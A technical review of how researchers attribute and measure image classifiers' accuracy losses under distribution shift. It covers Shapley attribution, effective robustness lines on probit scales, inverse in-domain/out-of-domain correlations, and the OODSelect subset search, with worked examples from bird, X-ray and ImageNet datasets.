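*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends Shapley attribution to segmentation, in which a model marks the exact area of a feature such as a brain lesion caused by multiple sclerosis. It treats the scanner and the annotator as separate mechanisms, so label differences get their own share of the gap instead of being left in the residual. This requires records of who annotated each image.

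*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for subgroups with large losses in accuracy, which an average can hide. A model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another may have lost far more than 2 points on some patients. The paper's procedure, SHIFT, first tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more than a tolerable amount of accuracy because the inputs changed. It separately tests for such a loss due to a change in the outcomes given the inputs. If either test finds one, SHIFT then tests whether a change in just one or a few variables could explain it.

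SHIFT has an advantage over the method of Zhang and colleagues because it doesn't need a detailed causal graph. But it rejects an explanation only if the data contradict it, so with a small dataset it will keep many explanations. It also needs named variables. A change in a single pixel isn't a useful explanation, so for images someone would have to record attributes such as scanner, background and pose.

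### Experiments with several shifts at once

Nobody knows how much each cause contributes to the gap between real datasets, so researchers have built datasets with known shifts to see how the effects combine. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used five image collections with labelled attributes, such as drawings of shapes in three colours and photographs of celebrities. From each collection they drew training sets with a spurious correlation, a scarce attribute, an unseen attribute, or a combination of these. In the test sets, every combination of attributes was equally common. Adding three real-world datasets gave them 168 pairs of source and target, on which they evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models.

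Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose, but adding a scarce or unseen attribute to a spurious correlation barely lowered it further. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the hardest shift largely determines the drop in accuracy when shifts are combined.

The effects may have added up poorly partly because the correlations alone could reduce accuracy to chance. The correlations were very strong, with only 1% of training images as counterexamples. A classifier that learned to name the shape from its colour would be right on a third of the test drawings, no better than guessing, so an unfamiliar background could hardly lower its accuracy further. The effects might add up better with a weaker correlation. The comparison was also small, with about 1,100 training drawings and 225 training photographs.

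Shapley values are easy to misread when effects overlap like this. Suppose a classifier would score 90% without any shift, 40% with a spurious correlation, 70% with an unfamiliar camera and 40% with both. Correcting the camera gains nothing if it is done first and 20 points if it is done after correcting the correlation, so the camera's Shapley value is the average, 10 points. The correlation's is 40 points. But a developer who fixes only the camera will gain nothing. The gain from each single correction is a better guide to what to fix first.

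*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted the training data and kept the test set fixed. Changing the class mix lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, even for a change about as large as going from 50/50 to 85/15 with two classes. Adding a moderate level of pixel noise to the training images lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and at a higher level accuracy collapsed in some runs. Class mix can matter much more when it differs between two test sets, because it then changes how much each class counts toward overall accuracy. This is how it produced a 15-point gap in the opening example.

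### What two datasets cannot identify

None of these methods can separate two causes unless the causes vary separately somewhere in the data. Suppose every source scan comes from a new scanner and an older patient, every target scan comes from an old scanner and a younger patient, and accuracy is 90% on the source and 75% on the target. Reweighting can't divide the 15-point gap between scanner and age, because no scan pairs a new scanner with a younger patient or an old scanner with an older one. More scans with the same two combinations wouldn't help.

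A third dataset can help if it shares one property with each of the others. If a third hospital has the new scanner and younger patients, and the classifier scores 84% there, the change of patients accounts for 6 points of the gap and the change of scanner for 9. A fourth hospital with the old scanner and older patients would show whether the two effects interact. These comparisons are valid only if the hospitals don't differ in other ways that affect accuracy, which is unlikely for any three hospitals. With dozens of hospitals, such differences are more likely to average out.

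Metadata can also help separate the causes of the gap within two datasets. If a tenth of the target scans came from the same scanner as the source scans, comparing that tenth with the source scans would hold the scanner fixed. Records of the camera, date, location, annotator and patient's age allow similar comparisons. These comparisons only work where the datasets overlap, and they can't isolate the effect of something that nobody recorded.

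Paired images provide the strongest evidence about a single cause. Ramos and colleagues photographed the same objects with two cameras, which rules out differences in subject and class mix. A hospital could scan the same volunteers on both scanners. To measure labelling differences, the annotators of both datasets could label the same images independently. But paired images measure the effect only for the scenes or patients they show. If an old scanner mainly obscures small tumours, scans of healthy volunteers will not reveal the problem.

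## Comparing many models on the same two datasets

Another way to hold the target's difficulty fixed is to test many classifiers on the same two datasets. The class mix, haze and wrong labels are then the same for every classifier, so any difference in their scores comes from the classifiers themselves or from chance in training. The comparison can show whether some classifiers lose less accuracy than others, but not why accuracy falls between the datasets.

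An accuracy gap alone can mislead, as the opening section showed, so researchers compare a classifier's accuracy on the target dataset with that of other classifiers with the same accuracy on the source dataset.

### The line and the height above it

They plot each classifier as a point, with in-domain accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-domain accuracy on the vertical one. The points often lie close to a straight line if both axes use a *probit scale*. The probit of an accuracy p is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) stays below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2, so the scale stretches the range near 100%. The line is

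probit(out-of-domain accuracy) = slope × probit(in-domain accuracy) + offset

Taori and colleagues used the similar logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)). They fitted the line to ordinary classifiers, trained without any special method for robustness, and defined *effective robustness* as a classifier's height above it:

effective robustness = out-of-domain accuracy − the accuracy that the line predicts from in-domain accuracy

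Suppose the line for some bird classifiers has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. An in-domain accuracy of 84.1% has a probit of 1, so the line predicts a probit of 0.5 on the target, which is an accuracy of 69.1%.

| Classifier | In-domain | Predicted on target | Measured on target | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 69.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| B | 93.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 9.2 | 0 |
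| B, guessing at random half the time | 71.7% | 52.9% | 67.1% | 4.6 | 14.2 |

Classifiers A and B have nearly the same accuracy gap, but A's gap is smaller than usual for a classifier of its accuracy, while B's is typical.

The last row shows how the measure can mislead. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random ones lifts the classifier above the line, even though its accuracy falls on both datasets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much a training method changes a model's accuracy on the target. For the random guessing, it is −17 points. The two measures also gave conflicting results for some networks trained on images altered to cause misclassification. On a test that scores the worst of several neighbouring video frames, the average effective robustness of such networks was 6.7 points, but the average relative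 robustness for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points.

### Where the line held and where it failed

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. They fitted a line to the 78 ordinary ones, relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on a second dataset. The line accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-v2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most methods meant to improve robustness left models on the line. The main exceptions among the more accurate models had trained on far more images, and their reported accuracy was only 1 to 2 points above the line. Extra data didn't always help, since a network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

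Miller and colleagues extended the comparison in 2021 to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later replication of it, and 98.4% for the FMoW satellite images. Training for longer, on more images from the source or with different settings moved models along the line but not off it. On iWildCam, where the scores are noisy, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch.

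In-domain accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% there, and the variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. The prediction also failed for some artificial changes to CIFAR-10, including random pixel noise.

To explain when a line appears, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case in which two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. In the target, the clouds' centres are α times as far apart and their spread is γ times as large, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained only on the source,

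probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy)

The random movement barely matters because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. The result holds only if the clouds keep their shape. Miller and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images. The line then accounted for 93% of the variation, compared with 44% for ordinary noise.

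The result also requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. If someone uses knowledge of the classifiers to choose the shift, the models' accuracies can stop falling on a line. This happened with ImageNet-A, a dataset of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The trend bends sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy because the images were selected from that network's errors.

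### When the models have different training data

Effective robustness also depends on which dataset is used to measure in-domain accuracy. This became a problem when researchers began comparing ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, which had trained on captioned images from the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared the ImageNet-v2 accuracy of models trained on ImageNet with that of CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. The YFCC models mostly scored higher than ImageNet models with similar ImageNet accuracy, but mostly scored lower than ImageNet models with similar accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

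A model trained on YFCC does relatively badly on ImageNet because it wasn't trained on ImageNet. The line therefore predicts a low score on the target, and the model beats that prediction. Using YFCC as the in-domain test gives models trained on ImageNet the same advantage.

Shi and colleagues' remedy was to predict the target accuracy from both in-domain accuracies, fitting a plane instead of a line:

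logit(target accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on dataset 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on dataset 2) + b

When ImageNet was the only in-domain test, models trained on 15 million LAION images had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points across four targets. Using the plane reduced this average to zero, and reduced the average for the YFCC models from 2.59 to 0.77 points. In the comparison with LAION models, the plane also raised the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, from 22% to 98%.

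Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models used without further training have no special effective robustness. The web images may still be useful. LAION may contain many drawings, in which case a high score on held-out LAION images partly measures how well a model handles drawings, and controlling for that score removes a real advantage. The plane also fits some models less well. OpenCLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded already trained on LAION still had an effective robustness of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8. Outsiders also can't apply the method to a model whose training data a company keeps secret.

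### What an upward line says about spurious features

Many people have taken the upward line as evidence that spurious features matter little. They reason that if models became more accurate on the source by relying on backgrounds, the more accurate ones should do worse on a target where backgrounds are misleading, and the line should slope down.

The bird classifier from the opening example shows why this doesn't follow. The background matches the label in 11/12 of source images and 2/3 of target images. Here it is next to an invented weaker classifier:

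| Classifier | Background agrees | Background disagrees | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 85% | 45% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Stronger | 95% | 35% | 90.0% | 75.0% |

The stronger classifier is more accurate on both datasets, so a line through the two classifiers' points slopes up. But its accuracy differs by 60 percentage points between agreeing and disagreeing images, compared with 40 for the weaker classifier. It is 10 points more accurate than the weaker classifier on agreeing images and 10 points less accurate on disagreeing ones, so its target accuracy would be lower only if more than half of the target images disagreed.

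If all the models rely heavily on the background, and to the same degree, they may still lie on one upward line well below the diagonal. Each will then have an effective robustness of zero.

In real data, higher accuracy on the first dataset sometimes goes with lower accuracy on the second, but whether this pattern appears depends on which models are plotted. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed. They retrained each network's last layer many times, for one to ten passes through the training data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-domain accuracy tended to be less accurate on images from the new hospital, although the in-domain differences were small.

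With all ten networks in one plot, and only the versions trained for ten passes included, the downward pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the networks had almost equal in-domain accuracies but very different out-of-domain ones. A large earlier study had reported the same vertical band and found no trade-off.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers, with a penalty for depending on the features in the same way. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-domain accuracy and then fell, so the version with the best in-domain accuracy was not the best one for the new hospital.

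Teney and colleagues found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. This is limited evidence of a general pattern in images, because two of the four contain text and another is Waterbirds, whose makers deliberately correlated the background with the type of bird. On the fifth, a set of yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse relations are. For a simple linear model, they prove that using one more spurious feature lowers the error on the source and raises it on the target, provided the feature changes enough between the two.

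### Subsets in which better models do worse

In the bird example, the downward relation is present in the target but hidden in the average. On the images whose background disagrees, accuracy falls from 45% to 35% as source accuracy rises. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such images without knowing which feature to look for. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

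1. Train many models on the source. Record each model's in-domain accuracy and whether it classifies each target image correctly.
2. Give every target image a weight between 0 and 1, and compute each model's weighted accuracy on the target.
3. Adjust the weights in small steps to make the correlation between this accuracy and in-domain accuracy as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight near the desired number of images.
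4. Keep the selected images, and compute the correlation again with models that played no part in selecting them.

The correlation uses probit accuracies and runs from −1 to 1. In Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, the models trained on photographs from three locations, and the target was a fourth location. For the chest X-rays, the models learned to detect whether an image shows any abnormality. They trained on four collections, and the target was MIMIC-CXR.

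| Target | Models trained | Correlation, all images | Selected images | Correlation, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.60 |

Better models can do worse on 77% of the X-rays and still do better overall, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. If a better model loses 2 points on the selected 77%, a gain of 6.7 points on the remaining 23% is enough to make up for it. So the 55,000 images don't show that better models are much worse for most patients.

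Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would produce a negative correlation, and they could have found some by luck, because any set of thousands of images includes some that the better models happened to get wrong. But the subsets they selected kept their negative correlation when separate models classified them, whereas subsets chosen by luck should have lost it.

Two other kinds of subset served as controls. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, like the full target, so using fewer images doesn't reverse the relation. The images that models misclassified most often had correlations near zero, so the selected images aren't simply the hardest ones. On the chest X-rays, the result also held when the models used for selection differed in design from those used for testing, such as ResNets and vision transformers, though the strength of the correlation changed. The method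 doesn't always find a large subset. With photographs, paintings and cartoons as the source and sketches as the target, the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 had only 250 of 3,929 images.

These controls are good evidence that the reversal is a stable property of the selected images for models trained on that source. They don't show that a naturally collected dataset would resemble the selection. All the models trained on the same source data, and the tests used the same target images. OODSelect lists images without describing what they have in common, so a hospital can't use it to identify similar patients of its own. The subset was also selected using knowledge of how models behave, and Miller and colleagues' theory allows the linear trend to fail in that case. Researchers can use such a subset to prove that an average hides a reversal, but not to estimate how often reversals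 occur in practice.

### Why the correlation doesn't name a feature

Wrong labels on some of the X-rays could also produce a negative correlation, without any spurious feature. With only two possible answers, a model that correctly recognises 90% of these patients' conditions scores 10% on them, while one that recognises 70% scores 30%, so better models score lower. The control with the most misclassified images doesn't exclude this, because it contains mainly images that weak and strong models alike get wrong. The correlation could be negative even if most of the 55,000 X-rays were labelled correctly, because accuracy on those could be about the same for all the models.

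Models like CLIP, used without training on the source, provide some evidence against this explanation. Their accuracy on the source had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy on the selected X-rays. If wrong labels were the cause, the models that did better on the source should have scored lower on the selection here too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since these models may differ mostly in how readily they predict an abnormality, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that the models may have seen the public datasets during training.

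Comparing the selected images with the rest gives clues to the feature. The share of X-rays without abnormalities was 39% in the selection and 38% overall, so a change in class mix isn't the explanation. The share with a finding labelled "Pleural Other" was 68% in the selection and 61% overall, and the shares by sex, race and presence of medical devices also differed. Any of these differences could be part of the cause or merely correlated with it.

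For ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models caption the images and suggest what distinguished the selected ones. The suggestions for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible, but those for a collection of everyday objects included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers found the method unreliable, and they add that models may use some features that people can't perceive. Confirming a candidate such as glare still requires an editing test.

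### Robustness on one target and on another

A model above the line on one target may be robust in general, or it may just suit that target. Comparing raw accuracies can't distinguish these cases, because a model with higher in-domain accuracy tends to score higher on other datasets too. The comparison has to remove the effect of in-domain accuracy first.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied language models rather than image classifiers. The task was to judge how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training. For each of the seven, they predicted accuracy from in-domain accuracy and took the *residual*, which is the measured accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. They then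 correlated the residuals for each pair of these seven datasets, which gives a partial correlation.

They found no overall pattern. The same two targets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations were no more consistent among larger models. Accuracy also varied widely between targets. The largest OPT model, trained on one of the datasets, scored 86.0% on a similar dataset and 49.7% on another, PAWS, where chance is 50%. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, since the residuals are mostly random variation when accuracy is near chance. The residuals also come from different points in one model's training, whereas the line for images compares many separately trained models.

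Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' effective robustness on artificially corrupted images and their effective robustness on ImageNet-v2. For images altered to fool the classifier, the correlation was −0.05. A model that resists added blur and noise may therefore have no advantage on newly collected photographs.

In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and target accuracy is 0.99 for ImageNet-v2 but only about 0.6 for sketches, other renditions and ImageNet-A. ImageNet accuracy therefore leaves much more of the variation on those targets unexplained, and models could agree or disagree in that unexplained part. *CNS-Bench* (2025) controls for in-domain accuracy to study the effect of model size. Within one family of transformers, the partial correlation between size and out-of-domain accuracy was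 −0.358, so the larger models' better scores came from their higher in-domain accuracy.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares the robustness of models that label every region of an image, using two datasets of street and indoor scenes. Robustness on one dataset had a weak positive correlation with robustness on the other, although in-domain performance on the two was highly correlated. The models were trained separately on each dataset, so this tests whether a model design, rather than a single trained model, is robust on both.

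The relation can also depend on the type of network, as it did for text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) evaluates 326 image models. Among convolutional networks, a group that includes ResNets, those that did better on shifted datasets tended to do worse on images altered to fool them. Among transformers, the correlation was positive. The negative correlation appeared after training on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet but not after training on the larger version.

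A fuller test for images would measure how far each model lies above the line on two collected datasets, such as ImageNet-v2 and ObjectNet, and correlate the two sets of distances. ImageNet-v2 may be a poor choice because most models lie very close to its line, and much of the distance that remains could be chance.
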